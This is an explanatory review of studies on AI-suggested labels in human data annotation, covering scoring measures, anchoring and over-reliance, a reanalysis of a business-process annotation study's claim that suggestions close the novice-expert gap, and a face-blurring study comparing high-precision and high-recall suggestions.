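# Do AI suggestions improve human annotation, and do they close the gap between novices and experts?

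## Human annotation and how help from an AI is measured

Annotators attach labels to data. They may, for example, draw a box around each face in a video frame or mark the interview passages that touch on a theme. Developers use these labels to train AI systems and to check the systems' output. For more than thirty years, some annotators have started from a machine's proposed answer, because correcting an answer usually takes less time than producing one. It is harder to say whether this also improves the labels. People may catch the machine's mistakes or be swayed by its answers, and the help may do more for beginners than for experts.

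The quality of labels limits what an AI system can do. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, argues that poor training data holds back a model's performance in practice even as algorithms improve. When test data contains errors, a system's correct answers can be marked wrong. Yet researchers often say little about how they produced their labels. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, audited 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. The papers commonly reported the number of items and something about the annotators' expertise. They often left out how the annotators were trained and how much they agreed, especially when people were judging a model's output.

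Beck also separates objective tasks, which have a true label, from subjective ones, on which people may reasonably differ. Scoring accuracy makes sense only for objective tasks. When annotators judge whether a joke is offensive, for example, a researcher can measure how AI assistance shifts their labels but cannot as easily say whether the labels improved.

### Suggestions, pre-annotations and visual aids

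A suggestion is a label that an AI proposes and the annotator can accept, change or reject. Some suggestions are entered only if the annotator selects them. A pre-annotation is a suggestion already filled in when the annotator opens the item, so leaving it unchanged counts as accepting it.

A visual aid helps the annotator without proposing a label. For example, a word processor's wavy underline marks a doubtful spelling but leaves the correction to the writer. In *Assisted Data Annotation for Business Process Information Extraction from Textual Documents*, Neuberger, van der Aa and colleagues (2024) tested AI suggestions alongside a different visual aid, a diagram that the software redrew from the annotator's own labels. A missing label showed up as a gap in the diagram.

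In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants saw a table from a company report and the AI's reading of it, for instance that the company's indirect emissions in 2020 came to 533 tonnes. They had to say whether the reading was correct.

### Scoring labels

Researchers score annotations against a gold standard, a set of labels they treat as correct. To see how the usual scores work, suppose a hotel review has twenty sentences, four of which mention the price. Ana has to find those four. She marks five sentences, three that mention the price and two that do not.

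Her precision, the share of marked items that are right, is 3/5 = 0.60. Her recall, the share of true items that she marked, is 3/4 = 0.75. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

The harmonic mean is low when either precision or recall is low. Someone who marked all twenty sentences would have perfect recall but an F1 of only 0.33. Accuracy also counts sentences correctly left unmarked. Ana gave the right answer on 17 of 20 sentences, so her accuracy was 0.85.

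Ben also marks three sentences correctly and two wrongly, so his scores equal Ana's. But he misses a different price sentence, and his two wrong marks are on different sentences from hers. They give the same answer on 14 of the 20 sentences, an agreement of 0.70. Part of that is luck, since two people who each marked a quarter of the sentences at random would agree 62.5 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.20, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another common measure, has a similar scale.

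If an AI marks five sentences in advance, again three right and two wrong, and Ana and Ben both accept its work unchanged, their agreement and kappa rise to 1.00, but their precision, recall, F1 and accuracy stay the same. A supervisor who compared their unaided work would have found six disputed sentences, which contained every error either of them made. Comparing their AI-assisted work turns up no disputed sentences, so it doesn't help the supervisor find the errors.

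Beck and colleagues warn that studies which judge pre-annotation by agreement may overstate quality for this reason. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, found something similar among 18 people labelling ambiguous video. Pre-annotations raised agreement, but the match to the group's consensus stayed at about 0.64. Pre-annotation does not always have this effect. In *Digital Registrar*, a study of pathology reports, kappa barely changed when two pathologists relabelled 196 cases without the AI's draft.

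### The arithmetic of reviewing a suggestion

Beck and colleagues sort reviewed items by whether the suggestion was right and whether the annotator accepted it. An accounting identity follows from that sorting. Let a be the AI's accuracy. Let k be the keep rate, the share of correct suggestions that the annotator leaves in place, and let c be the correction rate, the share of wrong suggestions that the annotator puts right. A final label can be right because the suggestion was right and survived, or because it was wrong and the annotator fixed it. So

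assisted accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·c

A hypothetical annotator reviews 100 suggestions with a = 0.80, k = 0.95 and c = 0.30, and would get 65 of the 100 right unaided.

| Final label | Suggestion was right (80) | Suggestion was wrong (20) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 76 | 6 |
| Wrong | 4 (overcorrections) | 14 (undercorrections) |

The assisted accuracy is 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. That is 17 points higher than the annotator's unaided accuracy, but only two points higher than that of the AI alone, which is the accuracy of its suggestions without human review. The annotator corrected six of the AI's wrong labels but changed four of its correct labels to wrong ones.

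Review improves on the AI alone only when the reviewer fixes more labels than they spoil, that is, when (1 − a)·c is larger than a·(1 − k). In the example, c has to exceed 0.20. If the AI's accuracy rises to 0.95 and the reviewer still overrules one correct suggestion in twenty, c has to exceed 0.95, which few reviewers could manage. A careful reviewer who improves a mediocre AI's labels can therefore make a very good AI's labels worse.

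An overall gain can also hide over-reliance, which means following the AI when it is wrong in cases where the annotator would have done better unaided. Suppose the annotator would have labeled 10 of the 20 items the AI got wrong correctly without help, but labels only 6 correctly after seeing its suggestions. The AI has then caused a net loss of four correct labels on these items, even though the annotator's total is much better. To detect this, a researcher needs unaided answers to the same items, because a correction rate of 0.30 (6 of 20) might only mean that the items were hard.

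The identity applies when annotators review one proposed label per item. When the task is to find things in a text or a video, the AI may also miss something, leaving the annotator no suggestion to correct. *A dataset of 200 structured product labels annotated for adverse drug reactions* reports that everything was labelled by hand, partly for fear that annotators would overlook whatever a pre-annotation had left blank. Studies also differ in what they mean by "corrected". Beck and colleagues counted a wrong suggestion as caught once the participant flagged it, and they asked only half of the participants for the right value.

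### What a fair comparison needs

A study of AI assistance needs scores for unaided work, assisted work and the AI alone. The unaided score is needed to tell whether the AI helped. If the study didn't also score the AI alone, a researcher would report the invented annotator's 17-point gain without knowing that the review contributed two points. The score for the AI alone is also necessary for any claim of complementarity, in which a human and an AI together do better than either does alone.

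The gold standard should come from people who did not see the suggestions under test. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (2016), Berzak, Huang and colleagues ran two programs for grammatical analysis on 360 sentences. Trained students corrected the output, while other students labelled the same sentences from scratch. Measured against the from-scratch labels, the programs chose the right part of speech for 95.3 and 95.6 percent of words. Each program scored close to 98 percent against a gold standard made by editing its own output. Better editing does not explain the rise, since students who judged the disputed labels without knowing their origin preferred the from-scratch version in 57 to 64 percent of cases. Berzak and colleagues attribute the effect to anchoring, the pull of a first proposed answer on a later judgment. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a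 similar inflation of scores for large language models.

In a within-subject design, one of two ways to compare conditions, each person works under every condition, so differences in talent cancel out. But people learn as they go. If everyone starts unaided and finishes with suggestions, practice will look like a benefit of the suggestions, while fatigue could make the suggestions look less helpful than they are. To deal with this, Neuberger and colleagues ordered their four conditions using a balanced Latin square. With conditions A to D, one such square uses the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each condition appears once in every position and directly follows every other condition exactly once.

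The study *Using Nonexperts for Annotating Pharmacokinetic Drug-Drug Interaction Mentions in Product Labeling* instead used a fixed order and ended with a second unaided round to measure how much people had learned. This last round gives some idea of how large the practice effect was but does not remove it from the rounds in between.

The items also need to be balanced across conditions. In *The Impact of Automatic Pre-annotation in Clinical Note Data Element Extraction*, Kuo, Huh and colleagues (2018) varied the order in which two annotators used a tool with pre-annotations and one without, but each tool always had its own set of 42 medical notes. The AI alone reached an F1 of 0.791 on the assisted tool's notes and 0.695 on the others when scored by whole note, but 0.500 and 0.529 when scored by sentence, so it is unclear which set was easier. The gold standard is a clearer problem, because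 the physician who created it used the same pre-annotations and tool.

In a between-subject design, different people work under different conditions. Practice affects both groups alike, but the groups may differ in ability, and chance differences only even out when the groups are large. *Analysis of Automatic Annotation Suggestions for Hard Discourse-Level Tasks in Expert Domains* (Schulz, Meyer and colleagues, 2019) had only five annotators for its medical texts, of whom three received suggestions and two never did. The researchers could compare each annotator with their own earlier, unaided work. Even so, one person in the control group departed sharply from the others in a single phase, and the group's overall agreement was 0.48 instead of 0.63.

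### Who counts as a novice

The experience gap is the difference in annotation quality between experts and novices under the same conditions, and its size depends on how researchers define the two groups. Neuberger and colleagues defined experts as people with at least one year of experience with BPMN, a standard notation for drawing business processes. Their study had 10 experts and 18 novices. Kuo and colleagues compared one practising physician with one graduate student in biomedical informatics. Berzak and colleagues' "expert" annotators were five university students who had completed two months of training and then five months of annotation work.

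These definitions mix up knowledge of the subject with practice at labelling. A cardiologist may know heart failure well but never have followed an annotation guideline, while a student with months of practice may apply the guideline correctly and still miss what a symptom implies. AI suggestions could make up for a lack of either knowledge or practice, but a study that finds novices doing as well as experts has usually tested only one of the two.

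Agreement is a poor substitute for a direct measure of expertise. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to agreement measures, notes that novices typically vary more in their labels and become more consistent with feedback and examples. But a uniform group of experts can also agree closely because its members share a bias.

### Studies from before large language models

In pre-annotation, a program labels the text first and people correct its labels. In 1993 the Penn Treebank team, which built a large collection of grammatically labelled English, reported that labelling words from scratch took twice as long as correcting a program's labels, with twice the disagreement among annotators and an error rate about 50 percent higher. Many later projects adopted pre-annotation.

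Medical researchers got less uniform results. In *Evaluating the impact of pre-annotation on annotation speed and potential bias*, Lingren, Deleger and colleagues (2014) tested pre-annotation on 1,400 clinical trial announcements. It cut the time per entity (a marked term, such as a drug name) by 14 to 21.5 percent, and they found no loss of agreement or performance. Kuo and colleagues compared that result with an earlier study in which annotators given a program's labels worked more slowly than those without them.

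*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) describes the most detailed of the early experiments. Two annotators labeled each word's part of speech, choosing from 36 tags. Fort and Sagot trained eight versions of a tagging program to pre-annotate the text, with accuracies from 66.5 to 96.4 percent. The best version cut the time for ten sentences from 7.5 minutes to about 2.5 for one annotator, and from 11.5 to about 2.5 for the other. Correcting the output of a version trained on only fifty sentences, which was 81.6 percent accurate, did not take significantly longer.

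Unaided, the more experienced annotator made scattered mistakes. With the best tagger's labels in place, the same person repeatedly accepted "adjective" for past participles, an error the tagger made regularly. Scattered mistakes by several annotators tend to cancel in a majority vote, unlike mistakes they all copy from one program. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without the pre-annotations, though they also felt that fully manual work made oversights more likely. If attention does slacken when suggestions are mostly right, k and c in the identity will change along with a, so raising a alone will not predict the result of a better AI.

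Fort and Sagot's figures also include an early example of the experience gap narrowing. With the best tagger, the experienced annotator's lead shrank from 4.3 percentage points to 1.1 because the less experienced annotator improved from 94.1 to 97.1 percent. With the 81.6 percent tagger, on different sentences, the lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.6, mostly because the experienced annotator fell from 98.1 to 95.8 percent, which Fort and Sagot attribute to a lapse in concentration. The less experienced annotator improved only from 94.6 to 95.2 percent. This evidence is thin, since it comes from two people and about 500 words per comparison. Both had also labelled the same sentences unaided beforehand, so practice may account for part of the gains, but it can hardly explain the experienced annotator's decline.

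## Annotating business texts with suggestions and diagrams

In an early experiment, Neuberger and colleagues had 31 people annotate short business texts under four conditions: unaided, with AI suggestions, with a diagram drawn from their own labels, and with both. Suggestions improved the labels a good deal, but the diagram alone did not. They also concluded that assistance brings beginners up to the level of experts, but their statistics do not establish this.

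The texts describe business processes, such as how an insurer handles a claim. Turning them into BPMN diagrams is slow work for analysts, so researchers want software to do it. They need labelled examples to build and test that software. The largest collection at the time, PET, had only 45 documents. Bellan, Ghidini and colleagues introduced it in *Process Extraction from Natural Language Text*. Neuberger (2025) reports in *Extracting Formal Process Model Information from Natural Language Text Descriptions* that a team of process experts once needed several weeks to collect and annotate 250 sentences.

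### Three steps for one sentence

Take the invented sentence "The claimant registers a claim, and then the claims officer examines it." An annotator works through it in three steps.

| Step | What the annotator records |
|---|---|
| Mentions | Actors: "the claimant", "the claims officer". Activities: "registers", "examines". Business objects: "a claim", "it" |
| Entities | "a claim" and "it" are the same thing |
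| Relations | The claimant performs "registers"; the claims officer performs "examines"; "registers" uses "a claim"; "examines" uses "it"; "registers" comes before "examines" |

A mention is a stretch of text labeled with a type. PET has seven mention types, including one for decision points, which words like "if" and "otherwise" often signal. The entity step groups mentions of the same thing, so that the software draws a claim mentioned twice as one claim instead of two. PET also has six types of relations, which connect the mentions.

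This short sentence has six mentions and five relations, and only "and then" has no label. One 40-word PET passage has 14 mentions, which cover all but eight of its words. Some labels are also counterintuitive. Most people would mark "decides" as an activity, but PET's guidelines require a different label. Mistakes in one step also carry over to the next. An annotator who overlooks "it" in the example loses one of the six mentions, one of the five relations, and the only entity that needed resolving.

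### How the suggestions and the diagram work

Three programs produced the suggestions, none of them a large language model. A statistical tagger proposed mentions, a neural network grouped those that refer to the same thing, and a set of decision trees proposed relations. The researchers trained the programs on 36 PET documents and kept the other nine for the study. Suggestions appeared at each step, and the annotator could confirm, edit or discard each one, or mark it for later review.

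A separate program drew the diagram from the annotator's labels. In BPMN, each participant has a lane, with activities shown as boxes joined by arrows. If the annotator forgets to record that registering comes before examining, the arrow between the two boxes is missing. Unlike colour cues that mark where an AI is unsure, the diagram contains no information from the AI, so annotators have to notice any errors in it themselves.

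That is harder than it sounds, because the program filled some gaps automatically. If an activity had no performer, the program assigned it to the closest actor to its left in the text. Suppose an annotator of the example sentence forgets to link "examines" to the claims officer. The claims officer is the nearest actor to the left, so the activity still appears in the correct lane and the diagram doesn't reveal the omission. With other word orders, the rule can pick the wrong actor. *A Universal Prompting Strategy for Extracting Process Model Information from Natural Language* (2024), by the same group, describes the same rule and includes a diagram in which the researchers had to correct one task's lane by hand.

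### The experiment

In a preliminary trial, experts took up to 25 minutes to annotate a whole PET document, which averages 168 words. Neuberger and colleagues therefore used four two-sentence fragments. Participants first had a short tutorial and a practice task without assistance. They then worked under all four conditions, in an order set by the balanced Latin square. About 71 percent of participants worked in technical fields, and 39 percent had no university degree.

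After each condition, participants filled in part of the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about workload. The researchers kept its scales for mental demand, effort and frustration, and reworded its performance scale to ask how uncertain people were about their labels. They left out physical demand and time pressure.

They chose the fragments by the number and type of labels in them, but do not say whether each fragment rotated through the four conditions. If one fragment always came with suggestions, the effect of the suggestions would be mixed up with the fragment's difficulty.

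The gold standard is better here because PET's labels existed before the study, so nobody had made them by editing the suggestions under test. But the AI had learned from documents labelled under the same guidelines, whereas the participants had only a tutorial. Its suggestions could therefore pass on PET's conventions, such as whether "the" belongs to a mention. In *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation* (2023), the group tested the programs behind the suggestions and counted a mention as wrong, along with every relation that depended on it, if a single "the" was missing. If the researchers scored people as strictly, some of the benefit of suggestions may have come from getting such details right. That accuracy is useful to anyone building a dataset, but it is weak evidence of how well the annotators understood the process.

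### Quality, workload and time

The table gives the average change from unaided work. An asterisk marks differences that were statistically significant after a correction for making several comparisons.

| Change from unaided work | Suggestions | Diagram | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention F1 | +0.141* | 0.000 | +0.132* |
| Entity F1 | +0.068 | −0.080 | +0.038 |
| Relation F1 | +0.224* | −0.025 | +0.179* |
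| Mental demand | −24.7* | −4.2 | −21.3* |
| Uncertainty | −21.1* | −4.7 | −24.4* |
| Effort | −22.4* | −5.0 | −21.1* |
| Frustration | −20.5* | −3.5 | −18.5* |
| Time in seconds | −24 | +68 | +56 |

With suggestions, relation F1 rose by 38.9 percent and mention F1 by 21.4 percent, while frustration fell by 51 percent. Adding the diagram to the suggestions made no significant difference to any of these measures. For relations, the researchers report that suggestions beat the diagram by 0.259, but the figures in the table give a difference of 0.249. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

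Suggestions had no significant effect on entities, but the study was unlikely to detect one. The fragments contained on average one entity that needed resolving, so a single mistake could greatly lower a participant's score. Based on the reported standard error, the true effect could plausibly range from a loss of about 0.13 to a gain of about 0.26.

People finished 24 seconds sooner with suggestions than when unaided, a difference well within what chance would produce. The only significant difference in time was that people took about a minute and a half longer with the diagram than with suggestions. Fort and Sagot, by contrast, measured large time savings from suggestions. Reviewing relations may take nearly as long as drawing them, since the reviewer still has to work out how the process runs.

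Lower uncertainty is harder to interpret. People may have felt surer because their labels were better, or because a machine had proposed them. To tell which, the researchers would need to know how often people kept good suggestions and corrected bad ones. They recorded every click, including each discarded suggestion, but did not analyse these logs in the paper.

In direct comparisons, the diagram did less for quality than suggestions did, for both mentions (p = 0.005) and relations (p < 0.001). Neuberger and colleagues suspect that their drawing program was the reason, because its diagrams could be hard to follow, especially for people without training. In a later paper on the annotation tool, TeaPie, reprinted in Neuberger's thesis, they describe the program as a rough prototype that sometimes drew confusing or incomplete diagrams. Twelve of the 31 participants did not find the diagram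 useful.

The short texts may also have limited the diagram's benefit. Overes and Santoro (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Business Process Visualisations*, reviewed research on such displays and found mixed results, with little impact on performance when a task is simple. Labelling relations is not simple, but a process described in two sentences is short enough to keep in one's head. A diagram might help more with a whole document, where an annotator can lose track of who does what, but the annotation study cannot show whether it does.

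### What the AI would have scored alone

Neuberger and colleagues report that people who reviewed suggestions scored higher than the suggestions themselves, by 0.100 for mentions, 0.181 for entities and 0.151 for relations. They show the average scores only in a chart, but the published differences and percentages are enough to derive most of them. If a gain of 0.224 in relation F1 is 38.9 percent of the unaided score, then

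unaided score = 0.224 / 0.389 = 0.58

The score with suggestions is then 0.58 + 0.22 = 0.80, and the score for the AI alone is 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65. The same steps give the scores for mentions.

| Derived F1 | Unaided | AI alone | People with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Relations | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.80 |

By these figures, the AI alone scored higher than the average unaided annotator, by about 0.04 for mentions and 0.07 for relations. Someone who accepted every suggestion unread would have got roughly a third of the benefit. The rest came from what people corrected, removed and added. For entities, the paper gives no percentage, but reviewed labels scored 0.181 above the AI alone and 0.068 above unaided work, so the AI alone scored about 0.11 below the average unaided annotator.

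The averages suggest complementarity, but the researchers report no significance test for the comparison with the AI, whose score is based on very little text.

The derived figure for relations needs more caution than the one for mentions. *A Universal Prompting Strategy for Extracting Process Model Information from Natural Language* gives the mention tagger an F1 of 0.69 on PET as a whole, almost the same as the derived 0.70. In *Beyond Rule-based Named Entity Recognition and Relation Extraction for Process Model Generation*, the relation program scored 0.82 when it started from correct mentions and entities, but only 0.31 when it relied on the other programs' output. The derived 0.65 may fall between these scores because the program in the annotation study started from mentions that people had already reviewed. If so, a fully automatic system would have scored below 0.65 and perhaps below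 the unaided annotators. The short fragments may also have helped, because the program made more mistakes when related words were far apart.

Better suggestions were already available in 2024. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released that year, scored 0.74 for mentions on PET after seeing three worked examples. It also scored 0.74 for entities, compared with the older program's 0.52, and 0.89 for relations. These scores come from whole documents and are not directly comparable with the participants' scores. Still, 0.89 is higher than the 0.80 that people reached with the older suggestions, and far stronger models have appeared since. Review tends to add less when suggestions are that good, so people may now add less than the 0.151 they added in this study.

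### The claim about novices and experts

The researchers had grouped the participants by BPMN experience into 18 novices and 10 experts. They expected the novices to score lower and tested this separately in each condition. In the results below, t is the gap between the groups divided by its standard error, and a negative t means that novices scored lower. The p value is the probability of a t at least that low if the two groups were equally good.

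| Condition | Mentions: t | Mentions: p | Relations: t | Relations: p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | −1.95 | 0.032 | −1.80 | 0.042 |
| Suggestions | 0.02 | 0.509 | 0.66 | 0.743 |
| Diagram | −1.17 | 0.128 | −1.18 | 0.124 |
| Both | −1.46 | 0.078 | −0.59 | 0.281 |

Only the p values for unaided annotation are below 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. Neuberger and colleagues infer that novices annotate no worse than experts when they have any of the three kinds of assistance. They expect this to shorten training and say it makes annotation teams easier to assemble. The study did not measure training time or test whether novices still did better after the suggestions were removed.

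The evidence for a gap in unaided work is thin. The researchers used one-sided tests, which can only show whether novices did worse. Two-sided tests would double the p values to 0.064 and 0.084, and neither would be significant. The researchers also report no correction for running eight tests, although they made one for their other comparisons.

The group sizes are also unclear. Ten experts and 18 novices make 28 people, not 31. The TeaPie paper counts 19 participants with no BPMN experience at all, which is already more than 18 novices. One of the eight tests has 28 degrees of freedom, which requires at least 30 people for this kind of test. Perhaps the analysis included all 31 people and the paper misstates the split.

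### Why a non-significant gap is not a closed gap

Even if the unaided gap were well established, the inference would fail, because a non-significant result can mean either that there is no difference or that the study was too small to detect one. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing a manuscript* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) lists this kind of reasoning, in which a researcher concludes that two effects differ because one is significant and the other is not, without comparing them directly.

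Leppink, O’Sullivan and Winston (2017), in *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?*, give an example with nearly the same structure. Two invented groups of 32 trainee doctors take a test of clinical reasoning twice. On the first occasion they average 10.53 and 11.44, a significant difference (p = 0.037). On the second they average 10.38 and 11.31, and the difference is not significant (p = 0.116). The gap has grown slightly, from 0.91 to 0.93, but by the reasoning in the annotation study it has closed. It lost significance only because scores varied more the second time.

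The mistake is common. According to *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences*, researchers who asked whether a treatment affected males and females differently ran the necessary test only 29 percent of the time. Most of the others compared whether the effect was significant in each sex.

With so few participants, assistance that did nothing would have a good chance of appearing to bring novices level with experts. If the true gap stayed as large as the unaided estimate, a rough calculation from the published t values shows that the test would miss it about 40 percent of the time for mentions and about 46 percent for relations.

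The diagram may well be an example of this. It passed the researchers' test for closing the gap, with p values of 0.128 and 0.124, but average mention quality did not change and average relation quality fell slightly. For the gap to close without the average rising, novices would have had to improve while experts got worse. With 10 experts and 18 novices, experts would have had to lose 1.8 points on average for every point novices gained.

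It seems more likely that the gap between novices and experts persisted with the diagram and that the study was too small to detect it reliably. Novices still scored lower in the diagram condition, with t values of about −1.2. The diagram could have closed the gap if it distracted experts and guided beginners, but the TeaPie paper describes it as especially helpful to people who knew BPMN, which would widen the gap. Those people could compare the diagram with the process they expected to see.

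### Testing the change in the gap

Assistance narrows the gap only if novices gain more from it than experts do. Since everyone worked under every condition, a researcher can subtract each person's unaided score from their assisted score and compare the two groups' average gains. Statisticians call a difference between these gains an interaction. If both groups gain 0.20, there is no interaction and the gap is as wide as before, whatever the p values for each group's gain. If novices gain 0.30 and experts 0.10, the gap has narrowed by 0.20, and a test of the interaction shows whether chance could easily have produced that much narrowing.

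Neuberger and colleagues report no such test, but the t values in the table allow a rough version of it. If the standard error of the gap is the same in both conditions, the test statistic is

(assisted t − unaided t) / √(2(1 − r))

where r is the correlation between people's unaided and assisted scores. The paper does not give r, so the table below uses two plausible values. With this many participants, a result above about 2.06 would be significant in a two-sided test.

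| Rough interaction test | Mentions, r = 0 | Mentions, r = 0.5 | Relations, r = 0 | Relations, r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 1.40 | 1.97 | 1.74 | 2.46 |
| Diagram | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 1.21 |

The gap between novices and experts shows no sign of narrowing with the diagram under either assumption. The evidence that suggestions alone narrow it is much stronger. In the relation task, t moved from −1.80 to 0.66, so novices went from scoring below the experts to scoring slightly above them. In the mention task, the gap almost disappeared. A loss of statistical power alone would not be expected to reverse the direction of a gap. Whether the change in the relation task is statistically significant depends on a correlation that can be calculated only from the raw data.

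The suggestions may also have really narrowed the gap between novices and experts. Several participants, most of them new to BPMN, said it was very hard to find relations and choose the right type. A suggestion offers a candidate relation with its type already chosen, and checking it takes less knowledge than coming up with it.

The gap probably narrowed without the experts' scores falling. The paper does not give separate averages for experts and novices, but the overall average relation F1 rose by 0.224. With this mix of participants, the experts' average could have fallen only if the gap had shifted by more than about 0.35 in the novices' favour. In Fort and Sagot's experiment, by contrast, one of the two cases of narrowing came mostly from a decline in the experienced annotator's work.

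The condition with both suggestions and diagrams weakens the evidence that suggestions close the gap between novices and experts. Novices in that condition again scored lower on both tasks, and the t value for mentions was still −1.46. The diagram may have given experts an advantage that offset the novices' gain, or the result for suggestions alone may be partly due to chance, as results from groups this small often are.

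Neuberger and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version of the study in 2025 in the proceedings of the CoopIS conference, with the same eight tests and conclusion. The TeaPie paper repeats that suggestions help bridge the experience gap. The researchers say they want to run a targeted study of how to assist people at different levels of experience. Their data is online, so anyone can calculate each participant's gain and run the missing test.

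## Marking faces and moving targets in video

Neuberger and colleagues gave all their participants the same kind of suggestion, whereas *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023) compared two. A restrained AI proposes only the labels that are very likely to be correct and so misses some, while a zealous one proposes every candidate and is often wrong. The study tested both with 78 professional annotators, who spent 3,466 hours marking faces in video. Both kinds of suggestion improved the labels by about the same amount, but the zealous AI saved over twice as much time.

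Xu and colleagues studied how people mark faces in videos from *Ego4D* (2021), a large collection of footage that people recorded with wearable cameras. Someone has to find and blur bystanders' faces before such footage can be released. Recall matters more than precision in this task because a missed face exposes a person who never agreed to appear, while blurring a patch of wall by mistake does little harm. One group worked unaided, a second received suggestions from a high-precision AI, and a third received suggestions from a high-recall AI.

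### One detector, two kinds of suggestion

Both AIs used the same face detector, RetinaFace. For each possible face, it returns a box and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The developer picks a threshold and discards every box that scores below it. Xu and colleagues set the threshold at 0.8 for the high-precision AI and at 0.01 for the high-recall AI, which therefore kept almost every candidate. A box with a very low score may contain a blurred face in the distance or a round lamp.

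The tracker, a program that links the boxes around one face from frame to frame, also affects the balance between missed faces and false boxes. When a person briefly turns away and the detector loses the face, the tracker can fill in the missing boxes. The longer it continues without a new detection, the more faces it recovers, but the more often it keeps drawing a box after the face has gone.

Annotators needed two clicks to reject a false box. Adding a missed face could require work on every frame in which it appeared, and a face visible for five seconds at 30 frames a second appears in 150 frames. The table shows how this affects the choice of threshold in an invented video with 100 faces, if adding a missed face takes only 20 clicks.

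| Invented example | High threshold | Low threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Faces marked | 88 | 97 |
| Faces missed | 12 | 3 |
| False boxes | 2 | 20 |
| Precision | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Recall | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| F1 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Clicks to correct everything | 244 | 100 |

Lowering the threshold adds 27 boxes, of which nine are correct. Extra boxes raise F1 only if the share that is correct exceeds half the current F1, and half is about 0.46 here. The share is 0.33, so F1 falls. But the extra boxes still save clicks, because they do so whenever that share is above 2/(2 + 20), or about 0.09. A developer who chose the threshold with the best F1 would therefore leave people with more work.

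Records from the original *Ego4D* project give some support to the idea that missed items take longer to fix than false boxes. Reviewers spent 115 hours removing false boxes from 115 hours of video, and 50 hours adding missed items to 35 hours of video. Per hour of footage, adding took 43 percent longer, even though a tracker helped by proposing boxes across frames. The records don't give the time per error, however, and the footage that needed additions may have been harder.

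The right threshold also depends on the footage, since one that leaves almost no faces to add by hand in an office scene may leave many in a crowded street. *The Visual Experience Dataset* (2024) used RetinaFace to blur bystanders in its first-person recordings. The detector found over 99 percent of faces in a sample of 150 typical frames, but only a little over 87 percent in the most challenging recordings.

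### Noticing what the AI got wrong

Counting clicks doesn't measure the work of noticing an error. *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulated AI. Participants looked at images of ten shapes and had to say whether each image contained a perfect T among shapes with off-centre crossbars. A blue box marked the simulated AI's supposed detection. In some images the box was around the wrong shape, and in others a real T was left unmarked.

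People did much worse when the AI had missed a T than when it had boxed a wrong shape. They had to examine only one shape to check a box, but all ten to check that nothing was missing. They also noticed fewer errors when the AI was very accurate.

Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could place its errors on images that were no harder than the rest. A real detector tends to miss small, blurred or half-hidden faces, which people also find hard to see. People may therefore find it even harder to catch an AI's misses in real video.

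High-recall suggestions replace some of this searching with checking, which helps only if people can easily tell when a suggestion is wrong. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts marked arousals, which are brief disturbances of sleep, in overnight recordings. The AI proposed many false ones, and with its help the experts' recall rose but their precision fell. One expert, who mostly added what the AI proposed, had the fewest misses and the lowest precision. Deciding whether a change in a sleep recording counts as an arousal takes judgment, so wrong suggestions are harder to spot there than in face marking, where almost anyone can see that a lamp is not a face.

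False alarms can also do more harm than misses when people are doing two tasks at once. Matzen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants tracked a target while an automated system monitored something else. The participants did worse when the system was prone to false alarms than when it was prone to misses, because they had to stop and evaluate every alert. The annotators who marked faces had no second task.

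Some newer projects use high-recall suggestions but have people look separately for what is missing. For *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of first-person video of emergency medical work, researchers used a high-recall detector to find faces that a first program had overlooked, then checked all the videos by hand for missed faces and false detections. In *SAM 3* (2025), which describes a model that outlines objects in images and video, annotators first judge the proposed outlines, then check whether any object lacks one, and then make corrections. Throughput doubled when other AI models took over the two checking steps, but this doesn't show whether the AI checkers miss the same objects as the first model.

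### Quality and hours per video

Xu and colleagues report the following averages.

| | Unaided | High-precision AI | High-recall AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 of the AI alone | – | 93.4% | 90.9% |
| F1 of the annotators | 94.5% | 96.9% | 96.8% |
| Hours per video | 1.05 | 0.91 | 0.73 |

Either kind of suggestion raised F1 by a little over two points. The unaided annotators were only 5.5 points short of a perfect score, so suggestions removed more than 40 percent of that shortfall.

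Both AIs scored lower on their own than the unaided annotators, so accepting every box unchecked would have produced worse labels than using no AI. The gain must have come from combining the AI's boxes with human review. This complementarity is clearer here than in the business-text study, where the AI alone beat the average unaided annotator on mentions and relations.

The high-recall AI had a lower F1 than the high-precision AI, but people who reviewed its boxes finished with almost the same score as those who reviewed the high-precision AI's boxes, and took 20 percent less time. Compared with unaided work, the high-precision AI saved 13 percent of the time and the high-recall AI saved 30 percent. *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025) reports a saving close to the latter, with pre-annotations of ambiguous video cutting the time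 by 35 percent for most of the 18 volunteers.

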